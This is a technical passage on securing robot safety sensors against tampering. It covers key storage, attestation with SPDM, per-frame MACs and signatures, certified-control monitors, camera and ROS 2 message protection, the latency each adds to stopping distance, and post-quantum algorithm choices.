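A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from small manufacturing differences in the chip. For instance, when some types of memory power up, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. A few cells settle differently each time, so the sensor needs an error-correcting code to get the same key at every start.

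Suppose one bit of the key is 1 and the code repeats it five times, as 11111. During enrolment the chip's pattern is 10110. The sensor stores 01001, which marks the positions where the two differ. At a later start, one cell settles differently and the pattern is 10010. The sensor flips the bits at the marked positions and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so it recovers the correct key bit. The stored differences can be public, but they reveal some information about the pattern, so a PUF needs many more pattern bits than key bits.

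In *Trusted Sensors for Participatory Sensing and IoT Applications*, Haider, Höberl and Rinner describe a camera prototype they built that derives a 128-bit key from the frequencies of 1,344 small oscillator circuits. At room temperature, 1.4% of the bits derived from these frequencies changed between readings. Assuming 2% to be safe, they calculated a failure probability of 1.3 in ten million. Their formula gives this figure for a single 31-bit block, and the key needs about 21 blocks, so the whole key would fail about three times in a million starts. With a simpler way of pairing the oscillators, the error rate was 7%, and the same error-correcting code would fail about once in 45 starts. A sensor that fails to recover its key can't sign its readings, so the robot would probably stop needlessly.

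For their later version, Haider and Rinner measured error rates of up to 9.16% and chose codes that can correct 10%. Recovering the key took about 30 milliseconds from memory cells and up to 100 milliseconds from oscillators, and this happens only at start-up.

The last option is a protected area of the main processor. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world", and the hardware prevents software in the normal world from accessing the secure one. In *Janus*, Longari, Jannone and colleagues use TrustZone in a controller for robot arms. They put an attack detector in the secure world, where it keeps working even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the low-level control software. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in TrustZone systems, but Longari and colleagues attribute all those they know of to vendors' software, not to the isolation itself.

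Janus assumes that the sensors are trustworthy, so it can't detect a false person reported by a sensor. It is more useful here as a model for protecting an on-board verifier. For the sensor itself, DICE is probably the cheapest option in a new design, because it needs little more than a secret and a hardware lock. A PUF is worth considering if attackers can open the housing, since its key exists only while the chip has power.

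### Enrolling the sensor in the robot

A certificate proves that the manufacturer made the sensor, but not that the sensor belongs on this robot. An attacker can buy the same model and tamper with it at leisure. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company network, which shouldn't admit every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The robot therefore needs a list of its own sensors. A sensible enrolment procedure would be as follows:

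1. A technician mounts the sensor and confirms its serial number and position.
2. The verifier checks the certificate chain and whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in it.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, and the sensor signs it to prove that it holds the private key.
4. The verifier compares the sensor's firmware and settings with the manufacturer's reference values and records the hash of its individual calibration.
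5. The verifier stores the public key together with the sensor's position, such as "front left".

A sensor's position also matters because a genuine sensor in the wrong place can cause false reports. If someone swaps the front and rear scanners, both still pass checks of their keys and software, but a person behind the robot appears to be in front of it.

A company with 500 such robots has 3,000 sensor keys to manage. It can instead issue its own certificates, which SPDM has commands for requesting and installing. Each robot then needs only the company's root key. But unless the certificates also name the robot and the position, any of the company's sensors, including one stolen from the storeroom, will work on any of its robots.

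The list and the reference values need as much protection as the keys. Someone who can add to the list can enrol a fake sensor, and someone who can edit the reference values can approve malicious firmware.

### Starting and measuring the software

Secure boot prevents a sensor from starting unapproved firmware. The sensor first runs code in permanent memory that nobody can change. This code checks the bootloader, a small program that loads the firmware, and the bootloader then checks the firmware. If either check fails, start-up stops, the sensor sends no readings, and the robot has to treat it as unavailable.

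Haider and Rinner compute a message authentication code for the approved firmware and store it in write-once memory. Each time the sensor starts, it recomputes the code and compares it with the stored one. This method needs no certificates, but it ties the sensor to one firmware version, and an update would need unused write-once memory. If the sensor instead checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, it can accept new versions.

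Secure boot keeps unsigned code from running, but its signature check accepts old versions, including any with a known flaw, because the manufacturer signed those too. The sensor therefore also needs to measure its software so that the verifier can tell which signed code is running. Each boot stage hashes the next one before starting it and stores the hash where the next stage can't alter it.

### An exchange with approved and altered settings

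Suppose a robot's front scanner has the serial number LS-4417. At start-up, the verifier and the scanner agree on an SPDM version and cryptographic algorithms. The verifier fetches the certificate chain and confirms that the scanner's key is on its list. It then sends a nonce and asks for all measurements. The scanner returns them with a signature. This signature covers the request, the reply and the earlier agreement on algorithms, so an attacker can't secretly switch the devices to a weaker algorithm. DMTF advises verifiers not to use the measurements until they have checked the signature.

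The values below are invented and shortened to four characters. A real SPDM nonce has 64 hexadecimal characters, and a hash from the common SHA-384 function has 96.

| Item | Recorded at enrolment | Reply with approved software | Reply after the calibration change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonce | none | 3f07 | b852 |
| Firmware hash | 9a41 | 9a41 | 9a41 |
| Settings hash | 77c0 | 77c0 | 77c0 |
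| Calibration hash | e2d8 | e2d8 | 1b36 |
| Device mode | normal | normal | normal |
| Signature | none | valid | valid |
| Result | none | accepted | rejected: unknown calibration |

If everything matches, the verifier authorizes the safety controller to use the scanner. The exchange takes place before the robot moves, so it doesn't lengthen the reaction time.

An attacker then gets access to the scanner's maintenance port. The scanner uses a calibration table to correct its distances in each direction, and the attacker edits the entries for a narrow sector so that the scanner subtracts 1.7 m. A wall 3.2 m away now appears to be 1.5 m away. The example robot in the first section needs 1.77 m to stop, so it halts although nobody is there. The attacker could instead add 1.7 m, making a person 1.2 m away appear to be 2.9 m away.

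When the scanner next starts, its firmware is intact, its key is genuine and its signature is valid. Only the calibration hash has changed. The hash doesn't show which entries changed, but SPDM also lets the verifier ask for the raw data, which an engineer could compare with the original table. The manufacturer can refuse to release the raw data if it is confidential.

The verifier would also reject a legitimate recalibration. Whoever recalibrates a sensor therefore has to update its reference value through a process that an attacker at the maintenance port can't use.

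SPDM can also reveal tampering by reporting a sensor's device mode, which shows whether the sensor is in recovery or repair mode and whether anyone has opened debugging access to its secrets, either since the last reset or at any time since it left the factory. DMTF states that a device shouldn't be trusted while such access is open.

The nonce shows that the reply is new. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. A signed timestamp requires one fewer message but needs a clock that the attacker can't change. Alternatively, a central service can broadcast a new identifier at intervals for all devices to include in their evidence, which suits a large fleet. However, an attacker who blocks these broadcasts can make a robot accept old evidence as current. Nonces are simple enough for a few sensors on one robot.

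### When a compromised sensor passes the check

In the example, the verifier caught the change only because the manufacturer had included the calibration table in the measurements. Otherwise, the two replies would have differed only in their nonces and signatures. SPDM has separate categories for firmware and firmware configuration, but DMTF largely lets manufacturers decide what each measurement covers. Hallyburton and Pajic note that firmware signatures typically cover the main program but not the calibration tables, configuration parameters and maintenance functions that also affect a sensor's output. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer for a list of everything the measurements include.

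Camera settings can also change after start-up. A robot's computer adjusts a camera through a control channel, and an attacker with access to that channel could change settings such as exposure without altering the firmware. In December 2025, the MIPI Alliance, the industry group responsible for the CSI-2 camera interface, released an extension that protects this channel from tampering, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*.

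Many sensors can't produce trustworthy evidence. Hallyburton and Pajic explain that an autonomous vehicle's main computer typically has a hardware root of trust, while its sensors may lack even secure boot. On such a sensor, malicious firmware can report the hash of the approved version. A separate security module connected to an old sensor can attest only to itself and to what the sensor sends it, so adding one doesn't solve this problem. A scanner connected only through on/off wires can't receive a nonce.

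The standards for better sensors already exist. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* uses SPDM to authenticate cameras, LiDARs and radars with a CSI-2 interface. It is intended for cars, but the alliance suggests it may also suit other machine vision. NVIDIA (2025) documents SPDM support in its network devices. Their evidence uses an older version, SPDM 1.1, so a robot's verifier may have to handle several versions. CoRIM, a common format for reference values, was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

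Even a complete measurement can't reveal malicious code that was added before the manufacturer signed the firmware, because the manufacturer would calculate the reference value from the infected version. A stolen signing key has the same effect. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend vetting suppliers and having independent experts audit the firmware. Both depend on people finding well-hidden code, so they reduce the risk without removing it.

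An attacker can also leave a genuine sensor connected to answer the nonces while another device supplies false data. To prevent this, the sensor and the robot must agree on keys during the authenticated exchange and use them to protect each frame.

### Stolen keys

An attacker with a sensor's private key can build a substitute that answers every nonce correctly and reports whatever hashes the verifier expects. Canon and Nikon faced this problem with cameras that added authentication data to photographs so that newspapers and courts could detect later editing. The software company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the keys from Canon cameras in 2010 and from Nikon cameras in 2011. It produced altered photographs that the manufacturers' verification software accepted as genuine.

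The cameras' owners had unlimited physical access to them, as does anyone who buys a robot sensor. Birkholz and colleagues list physical attacks on a chip, such as opening its package, disturbing its power supply or clock, and measuring its power consumption and radio emissions. Specialised hardware can resist these attacks, at a cost. At the other extreme, they mention simple devices such as Bluetooth speakers, whose only real protection may be a sturdy housing.

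Designers should assume that someone will eventually extract a key, and should limit what that person can do with it. If every sensor of a model shares one key, a single extraction compromises all of them. Giving each sensor its own key limits the attacker to imitating the sensor they opened, and a robot that accepts only enrolled sensors will reject the imitation unless that sensor was enrolled with it.

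### Checking the software while it runs

Start-up measurements describe the software as it was when loaded. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in approved firmware can run code that exists only in the sensor's working memory, without changing the stored hashes. Sending nonces more often doesn't help, because the sensor can sign an old measurement with a new nonce. A robot that runs for three weeks without restarting its scanner could receive a new signature every minute for hashes that are three weeks old.

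Runtime attestation measures the software again while the sensor is working. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend it for LiDARs and cite two designs for small embedded devices. One of them, VRASED (2019), combines attestation code in permanent memory with a small hardware monitor that restricts access to the key. Its developers proved mathematically that the design has the security properties they specified. The measurement must run without interruption, so the processor can't do anything else until it finishes.

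RealSWATT, from 2021, avoids this delay by running the attestation continuously on a separate processor core. The verifier measures how long the device takes to calculate its answer, because malicious code that hides from the calculation would slow it down. This method needs no special security hardware, but it does require a spare processor core and a connection with predictable delays, which a robot's internal cable can provide more easily than a wireless network.

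Suppose a sensor has 16 MB of firmware and can hash 100 MB per second, so a full measurement takes 0.16 s. If the sensor can't report people during the measurement, the robot's reaction time grows by 0.16 s. At the speeds used in the first section, the person and the robot come 0.42 m closer in that time, so the required separation distance rises from 1.77 m to 2.19 m. The sensor could instead hash the firmware in short slices between readings. This barely affects the reaction time, but malicious code could move from a part the sensor has yet to check to one it has already checked.

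Periodic checks can also miss short attacks. If the sensor measures itself once a minute and malicious code is present for two seconds at a random time, the chance that a measurement falls within those two seconds is about one in 30. Code that can predict when the measurement will happen can remove itself beforehand. Even a brief false report of a person is enough to stop a robot, so runtime attestation is better at exposing a lasting compromise than at preventing a single stop.

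Recent standards provide some of the necessary parts. In the 2025 version of SPDM, a sensor can report that a measurement has changed since an earlier reply, and the robot can subscribe to selected events. These functions report only changes that the sensor itself detects. OpenPRoT, an open specification for hardware roots of trust, builds on RFC 9334, DICE and SPDM, and its referenced standards include a runtime attestation service. But Hallyburton and Pajic wrote in 2026 that runtime attestation was not yet standard for sensors. They warned that it could add delay, fragile dependencies and new points of failure. On a robot, each failure of the attestation itself could cause another needless stop.

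Haider and Rinner exclude runtime changes from their threat model because they see too little economic motive for attacking each sensor this way. Their reasoning is plausible for a network of cheap environmental sensors, where one false reading matters little, but less convincing for a robot, because an extortionist may need to compromise only one sensor to halt a production line.

A simpler measure is to restart the sensors regularly. Restarting removes malicious code that exists only in working memory, and it produces new measurements. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that forces a restart if it stops receiving recent, valid attestation results. A robot can't detect people with a sensor that is restarting, so it should restart its sensors while stationary.

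### Updates, revocation and replacement

An update changes the firmware hash, so the verifier has to receive the new reference value before the updated sensor restarts. Otherwise the robot will reject its own sensor. During a gradual update of a fleet, the verifier should accept both versions for a limited time and then reject the old one, particularly if the update fixed a vulnerability. A sensor can report a security version number over SPDM, which lets the verifier set a minimum instead of listing every outdated hash.

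With DICE, an update may also change the sensor's key. If the manufacturer keeps the first measured code small and permanent, later updates leave the sensor's basic identity unchanged. If an update changes that code, the sensor gets a new CDI and needs a new certificate. A robot that recognises the sensor only by its old key would then treat it as an unknown device.

Revocation withdraws trust from a key before its certificate expires. The operator can delete a lost or stolen sensor's key from the robot's list. If a manufacturer's key is stolen, however, the operator may have to reject every sensor certified with it. An operator that enrolled each sensor individually can keep trusting the keys it recorded before the theft and refuse new ones, provided the thief didn't also get the sensors' private keys.

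The verifier must check every certificate in the chain against an up-to-date revocation list. A robot that has been offline for a month may still accept a sensor whose key was stolen three weeks ago. But if the robot refuses to work without a new list, an attacker can stop it by cutting its network connection. One compromise is to let an offline robot keep using its enrolled sensors but not enroll new ones.

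This compromise causes problems when a scanner breaks during a night shift. The technician fits a spare, but the robot has no record of its key and won't start. Under pressure to resume work, the technician may look for a way to switch off the check, and an attacker could later use the same override. The operator can avoid this by enrolling spares in advance. The verifier then has the spare's key, and the technician only has to assign the spare to the empty position and confirm the installation with a personal login. The verifier should run the full exchange before the robot moves again.

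The old scanner still contains a valid key, so the operator should remove that key from the robot's list at once, even if the scanner seems beyond repair. If the scanner comes back from repair, the operator should enrol it again like a new device. The record of debugging access can show whether someone opened the scanner's internals while it was away. An opened scanner isn't necessarily compromised, since the repair may have required opening it, but the manufacturer should confirm the work before the operator puts the scanner back into service.

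## Signing each reading without slowing the stop

Attestation does not protect the readings, because another device can supply them while the genuine scanner answers the nonces. Each reading therefore needs its own tag, which the robot has to check while a person may be walking towards it.

### Signing on the host or inside the sensor

Early work on signed readings concerned smartphones, whose owners can easily fake a GPS position or alter a photo. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, a workshop paper from 2010, proposed two designs that trade security against extra hardware. Saroiu and Wolman (2014) describe both in detail in *Trusted sensors*, a patent they applied for in 2010.

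In the cheaper design, the device's main computer signs the readings. A program called a hypervisor divides the computer into virtual machines, which are isolated software environments. Applications run in the ordinary ones. A separate "root" machine, which the user can't access, reads the sensor and the clock, has a TPM sign both values and passes the signed pair to the application. The application can discard the pair but can't change it without invalidating the signature. Secure boot ensures that the approved hypervisor starts, and a hardware unit stops the ordinary machines from bypassing the hypervisor through direct access to memory.

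This design works with existing sensors, so a robot can keep the cameras it already has. However, it doesn't protect the cable. The root machine signs whatever arrives at the connector, so it would also sign the output of the video adapter that *Signing Right Away* describes. A flaw in the hypervisor would expose every sensor at once.

In the more secure design, each sensor has its own key and signs the raw reading before it leaves the housing. An attacker who controls the cable or the main computer's software then can't alter a reading unnoticed. The sensor's firmware remains exposed, because code like Hallyburton and Pajic's would change the point cloud before the sensor signs it. The physical scene also remains exposed, and Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), give the example of someone holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor. Signing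 also takes computing power, and Saroiu and Wolman note that a sensor with a faster processor costs more and uses more energy.

The patent allows the main computer to sign for any sensor that can't sign its own readings. A robot with one new LiDAR and three old cameras could start this way. Its verifier should record which device made each tag, since a tag from the main computer proves less than one from the sensor itself.

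The phone designs need some adaptation for robots. They are built for cases where the phone's owner might falsify readings and a distant server can check them whenever they arrive. A robot's operator wants true readings, and the robot has to check them within milliseconds.

### Raw data or the conclusion

A designer can have the sensor sign its raw data, or have the perception computer sign its conclusion, such as "person at 1.8 m". The conclusion fits into a few dozen bytes, and a safety controller can use it directly. But the signature proves only that something on the perception computer requested it, and malicious code there can request one too. Shen and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they altered robot messages before SROS 2 protected them.

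Signing the raw data avoids this problem, but a safety PLC can't run a neural network, so it can't find the person in a signed picture. If other software processes the picture first, the signature no longer matches. Liu and colleagues point out that even a harmless change like cropping a photo invalidates its signature. Their remedy is to run the processing program in a protected environment, where it checks the sensor's signature and then processes the reading. An attestation of the program lets the recipient trust the result. On a robot, the entire neural network would have to run in that environment.

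A less demanding compromise is to include in each conclusion the hash of the frame it came from. The verifier can then check that the frame exists, is recent and has a valid tag. An attacker can no longer report a person without a genuine frame, but can still attach a false report to a genuine picture of an empty corridor. After an incident, an engineer could discover the mismatch by running the stored frame through a clean copy of the software.

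### Certified control

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) take a different approach for autonomous cars in *Certified Control*. The complex perception and control software must find evidence that an action is safe, while a small, separate monitor only checks that evidence. The software submits a "certificate" containing a proposed action, some signed sensor readings and, optionally, an interpretation of them. These certificates are unrelated to public-key certificates. If the evidence is insufficient, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

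Their main example uses LiDAR, where each point is evidence that nothing blocked the light between the sensor and that point. If points beyond the stopping distance cover the whole lane without large gaps, no obstacle bigger than the gaps can be within that distance. Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that the monitor checks that the points are authentic, far enough away, spread to the edges of the lane and dense enough.

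Suppose malicious software tries to hide a mailbox 10 m ahead. If it submits the points on the mailbox, they are too close. If it leaves them out, they leave a gap. If it fills the gap with invented points, those points have no valid signature. Signing is essential to the design because software that could invent points could satisfy the other three checks.

The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it as snow, and the monitor accepted certificates from which the software had correctly removed the confetti. When they made the software wrongly remove plastic cables standing in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code and the software it checked had 2,162, so the team was able to verify the monitor with a hand-written proof. The car ran without signatures. Richmond tested signatures separately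 in a simulation.

The protection keeps the robot from moving on forged evidence that the path is clear, but it does not stop false reports of a person from halting it. An attacker who controls the perception software can still halt the robot by submitting a bad certificate or none. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this becomes more problematic when stopping is risky, as it is for a walking humanoid.

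A designer could reduce the problem by letting a second, independent program submit certificates. The monitor would let the robot continue if either program proved the path clear, so an attacker who took over only one could no longer halt the robot. This would not weaken the protection against collisions, which depends on the monitor and the sensors rather than on which program submits the certificates. Jackson and colleagues did not propose or test this variant.

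Certified control also can't show that an obstacle is a person. Its LiDAR certificate concerns only empty space, and a paper bag leaves the same gap as a rock of the same size. With one of Richmond's settings, the certificate ruled out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide 3.7 m away. The sensor had only 16 rows of measurements, so a thin horizontal object, perhaps even an outstretched arm, could lie between two rows. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) calls the method's usefulness for object detection uncertain.

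### What the tag has to cover

A tag protects only the data that went into its calculation. For a robot's sensor, a reasonable formula is:

tag = MAC(key, sensor identity ‖ frame counter ‖ time ‖ settings hash ‖ data hash)

The symbol ‖ means that the sensor joins the fields end to end. Suppose a front scanner takes 20 scans a second, and its frame 8,120 shows a worker 1.5 m away. Each field prevents a different misuse of genuine readings:

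| Field | What an attacker could do without it | What the verifier checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor identity | Pass off the rear scanner's reading of a person as the front scanner's, if both use the same key | The identity belongs to the expected position |
| Frame counter | Send frame 8,120 again after the worker has left | The counter is higher than the last one accepted |
| Time | Deliver every frame 3 seconds late, so that the robot reacts to people who have already gone | The frame is recent enough |
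| Settings hash | Switch the scanner to a test mode that outputs an artificial scene | The settings are the approved ones |
| Data hash | Attach the tag and the other fields to different distances | The received distances give the same hash |

The counter can't reveal a delay, because late frames still arrive in the right order. Richmond's signatures therefore include a timestamp, and the monitor rejects any point whose time differs too much from its own clock. She suggests that the limit can be fairly generous, since a car's surroundings rarely change very quickly. On a robot near people, however, if the verifier accepts scans that are 100 ms old, the designer has to add 100 ms to the reaction time. The person and the robot in the running example approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so they are 0.26 m closer than a scan of that age shows.

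Timestamps also require the two clocks to agree, and an attacker may be able to shift one of them. The verifier can instead compare the frame counter with its own clock. A scanner that sends a frame every 50 ms should reach frame 1,200 after a minute. If an attacker delays each frame by 1 ms more than the one before, the frames arrive 51 ms apart, which looks almost normal, but the verifier can detect that frame 1,200 is 1.2 seconds late.

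Ordinary quartz clocks drift too. An error of 50 parts per million adds up to 3 ms a minute, or about 1.4 seconds in an eight-hour shift. The verifier should therefore send a nonce every few minutes for the scanner to include in its next frame. The time between sending the nonce and receiving that frame is an upper limit on the frame's age, and the count can restart from there.

Saroiu and Wolman doubted that every sensor could have its own secure clock, so their patent uses one protected counter for the whole device. For each reading, the sensor increments this counter and signs its value together with the data. If a reading has counter value 41, and two trusted time readings have values 40 and 42, the sensor must have taken the reading between those two times. If the two times are less than a minute apart, a server can treat the reading as recent. A minute is too long for stopping a robot,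 but the method could establish the order of events for an accident investigation.

The settings matter because a genuine sensor can output invented data. Liu and colleagues mention GPS receivers with a "simulated mode" that reports false positions, which can still carry a valid signature. In their design, a trusted camera therefore returns its resolution, exposure, focus mode and other settings with each photo, and the signature covers them all. The hash in every frame complements attestation, which records the settings only when the sensor performs it. Compromised firmware could still report the wrong hash.

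The fields should also have fixed lengths. Otherwise, frame 12 with a distance of 345 cm and frame 123 with a distance of 45 cm both become "12345", and a tag for one is valid for the other.

### Digital signature or MAC

A sensor can tag its frames with a digital signature or a MAC. For a MAC, the sensor and the verifier need a shared secret key, which they can agree on during the SPDM exchange at start-up. Each side sends the other a temporary public value, and both calculate the same secret from these values. The sensor signs its part of the exchange with its identity key, which proves that the secret is shared with this sensor and not with a device in between. Both sides derive session keys from the secret and agree on new keys after a restart, so frames from before the restart fail the check whatever their counters are.

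Richmond assumed a sensor and a monitor that can communicate in only one direction. They can't agree on a key, so the manufacturer has to build the same key into both during assembly. This makes a stolen key much harder to replace.

Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so only the sensor and the verifier should store the key, not the perception computer between them. The perception computer can still read the distances and pass them on with the tag, but malicious code there can't create a valid new tag. If several components need to check the same frames, the sensor should share a different key with each and send a tag for each.

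A digital signature needs no such precautions, because the public key can't create signatures. After an accident, it can also show an outsider that the sensor signed the reading, whereas a MAC could have been made by either the sensor or the robot's verifier. A sensor can combine the two methods by putting a MAC on every frame and, once a minute, signing a hash of the last 1,200 frames for the log.

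The usual argument for MACs is speed. Richmond timed four methods on a 2017 laptop, using each to tag 100 simulated LiDAR points separately. The keyed hash in the table is a simple form of MAC, Ed25519 is a digital signature designed for speed, and RSA and DSS are older signature methods. The last two columns convert her times into extra separation distance at 2.6 m/s.

| Method | Sign 100 points | Sign and verify 100 points | Extra distance for 100 tags | Extra distance for one tag |
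| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyed hash | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms | 3.5 mm | 0.04 mm |
| Ed25519 | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms | 47 mm | 0.5 mm |
| RSA | 502 ms | 506 ms | 1.32 m | 13 mm |
| DSS | 297 ms | 806 ms | 2.09 m | 21 mm |

The number of tags matters at least as much as the method. One RSA signature for a whole scan would add less stopping distance than 100 Ed25519 signatures. However, almost all of RSA's time goes into signing, which is a drawback for a sensor with a weak processor, while Ed25519 takes longer to verify than to sign.

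Richmond concluded that the keyed hash and Ed25519 were fast enough for a LiDAR that produces a scan every 50 ms. That holds for 100 points, and her certificates contained only about 70. But a full scan had more than 25,000 points, and the sensor can't know which of them the software will select, so it would have to sign them all. At the measured speeds, that would take about 160 ms with the keyed hash and 1.4 seconds with Ed25519. Dedicated hardware could be much faster, but the laptop times do not show that signing every point is practical.

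The sensor could instead sign blocks of 100 points, and the software would submit whole blocks. Each scan would then need about 250 signatures, which take about 14 ms with Ed25519, plus the time to hash the blocks. In a variation that Jackson and colleagues suggest, the monitor gets the readings directly from the sensor, and the software only indicates which readings to check. One tag per scan would then be enough.

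### Why checksums don't stop forgery

Industrial data links already protect safety messages against faults. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*, a specification for camera data, includes three typical measures. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects transmission errors, a frame counter detects lost or duplicated frames, and a timeout detects missing data. These measures resemble the fields of a signed reading, but none of them uses a secret.

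A CRC treats the message as a long binary number, appends zeros, divides the result by a published number using arithmetic without carries, and sends the remainder with the message. Suppose a device sends the bits 1101 and the divisor is 1011. With three zeros appended, the remainder is 001. If interference flips the second bit, the receiver gets 1001, calculates the remainder 110, and rejects the message because 110 doesn't match the 001 it received. An attacker who flips the same bit can also replace 001 with 110, and the receiver will accept the forgery.

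A longer CRC doesn't help, since anyone can calculate it. The attacker doesn't need to know the message, because flipping the second bit changes the remainder by the same pattern, here 111, whatever the other bits are. An attacker can also renumber frames if no MAC covers the counter, and prevent a timeout by sending frames on schedule.

A MAC also detects accidental errors, but the CRC is still useful because a well-chosen one is certain to catch some common faults, such as a single flipped bit, and helps to tell faults from attacks. In the MIPI specification, the sender applies the security functions before the safety functions, so the receiver can check the CRC first. A wrong CRC suggests a bad cable or interference. A correct CRC with a wrong MAC means the message arrived as sent, but the sender lacked the right key or the two sides have lost their common session. The robot can use this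 difference to decide how to respond.

### Protecting camera data

The CSI-2 camera interface has no authentication of its own, which makes the video adapter attack possible. MIPI Alliance's security framework adds MACs that protect the data from the sensor chip to the processor chip. Devices along the way, such as bridges or an interposer in the cable, can forward the data but can't change it unnoticed.

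The framework offers two MACs, both based on the standard cipher AES. AES-CMAC is for sensors with limited hardware. It encrypts the first block of data, combines the result with the second block, encrypts again and continues to the end, so each step must wait for the previous one. AES-GMAC is for sensors with dedicated security circuits. It multiplies the blocks by powers of a secret value, adds the products, and masks the sum with an encrypted nonce. Hardware can do the multiplication and addition for many blocks at once. Only AES-GMAC also lets the sensor encrypt the picture.

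AES-GMAC becomes insecure if a sensor uses the same nonce for two different frames under the same key. An attacker can combine the two tags to cancel out the masks, then work out the secret value and forge tags. If the nonce comes from the frame counter, a camera must switch to a new session key whenever its count restarts at zero.

A manufacturer can also choose whether the camera sends a tag for every message, for every type of data or once per frame. If each of a picture's 1,080 lines is a separate message with a 16-byte tag, the tags add about 17 kB to a 4.1 MB picture, or 0.4%. The receiver can then check each line as it arrives, whereas with a single tag per frame it can't trust any line until the last one arrives. Checking lines early makes little difference to a person detector that needs the whole picture anyway.

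For a person sensor, the tag should cover every pixel that the detector uses. Protecting only part of each frame uses less computing power and produces less heat, and the camera can change the protected part from frame to frame. But the camera spoofing tool described earlier can replace just a horizontal strip of a picture, so it could insert a false person outside the protected part.

CCISE, the control-channel extension of December 2025, complements these tags. Without it, an attacker could change the camera's exposure and the resulting picture would still carry a valid tag. MIPI Alliance has also announced updates meant to halve the number of handshake steps before a camera can send protected video. This would shorten the wait after a restart but would not make the robot react faster to a person.

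MIPI Alliance makes the specifications available only to its members and gives no figures for the delay they cause. A robot builder therefore has to get the figures from the camera's manufacturer or measure the delay.

### Protecting ROS 2 messages

SROS 2 protects messages between the robot's programs using the security functions of DDS, the messaging standard on which ROS 2 normally runs. Each program receives a certificate and a signed list of the topics, or named channels, on which it may send and receive. When two programs connect, they check each other's certificates and agree on keys. For each topic, the engineer can choose no protection, a MAC, or a MAC and encryption. DDS calls the MAC-only setting "sign", although it does not add a digital signature to each message.

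The permission list can stop a compromised music player from publishing on the topic for detected people. But a program normally shares one key with all recipients of a topic, so a malicious recipient could forge messages to the others. DDS has an option that adds a separate tag for each recipient, but this takes more computation. No setting helps against malicious code inside a program that has permission to send, as in the attack by Shen and colleagues.

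SROS 2 also can't replace signing in the sensor, because its protection begins in the driver, the program that receives the sensor's data and publishes it as ROS messages. A designer can combine the two by sending the sensor's original bytes and tag inside the protected message. The driver often converts units or corrects lens distortion, so it has to send the original data alongside the converted version, which increases traffic.

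The delay from SROS 2 depends on the size of the messages, the processor and the DDS software, so a measurement from one robot is a poor guide to the delay on another. An engineer can measure it by timing the same messages on the robot's computer with protection on and off, while the rest of the software is running. The slowest messages matter more than the average, because the separation distance has to cover the worst case.

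### What the delay costs

At the example's closing speed of 2.6 m/s, each millisecond of delay adds 2.6 mm to the separation distance. A 5 ms delay hardly matters in a factory, but a 100 ms delay may require moving a fence or slowing the robot.

Hashing the data can take longer than calculating the tag. Suppose a LiDAR scan has 25,000 points of 12 bytes each, or 300 kB, and the processors at both ends hash 100 MB per second. Each takes 3 ms, so hashing adds about 16 mm of distance in total. A camera picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with 2 bytes per pixel is 4.1 MB and takes each processor 41 ms. At 30 pictures a second, a new one arrives every 33 ms, so the processors would fall further behind with every picture. Cameras therefore need hashing or MAC hardware.

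Most of this delay is avoidable. The sensor can hash the data while it is still measuring, and the receiver can hash each packet as it arrives, so each has only the last packet left to process. The perception software can start on a frame immediately while the verifier checks the tag in parallel. If detection takes 100 ms, a fraction of the total delays that Bricher and Müller measured, and the verifier needs 6 ms, the check finishes long before the detection result is ready.

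A robot can also start braking on a report before the verifier has checked it, so the signature adds nothing to the time it takes to stop for a real person. If the report turns out to be false, the early braking does little harm, because braking at 2 m/s² for 6 ms reduces the robot's speed by only about 1 cm/s. Even 100 ms of braking only slows it from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s.

This shortcut works only for reports of people. An attacker who wants to hide a person sends forged frames that show an empty path, and nothing triggers the brakes until the verifier rejects one. If the assessment includes such attacks, the designer has to allow for the full checking time in the separation distance.

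### How long the algorithms will last

An industrial robot can remain in service for more than a decade, and its cryptography may not stay secure that long. Large quantum computers would break RSA, DSS and Ed25519, so standards bodies have chosen post-quantum algorithms that should withstand them. For a sensor, the main drawback of these algorithms is the size of their signatures. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long. Signatures in ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard from the US standards institute NIST, are 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, and the smallest in SLH-DSA, a more conservative alternative, are 7,856 bytes.

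On a 100-megabit-per-second link, the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 0.2 ms to send and adds 0.5 mm to the separation distance. On an older 1-megabit-per-second machine network, it takes 19 ms and adds 50 mm. Signing each of 25,000 LiDAR points separately would add 60 MB to every scan, which rules out that design.

Session keys largely avoid this overhead. The sensor needs the large signature only at start-up, when the robot is stationary, and afterwards puts a short MAC on each frame. Known quantum attacks weaken MACs far less than RSA or Ed25519. That resistance is a better reason to use MACs than their speed, since one Ed25519 signature per scan is already fast enough.

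Replacing older algorithms became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had issued a warning three days earlier that also did not specify which systems were affected, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). A robot builder therefore can't tell from these announcements whether a particular scanner's signatures are at risk.

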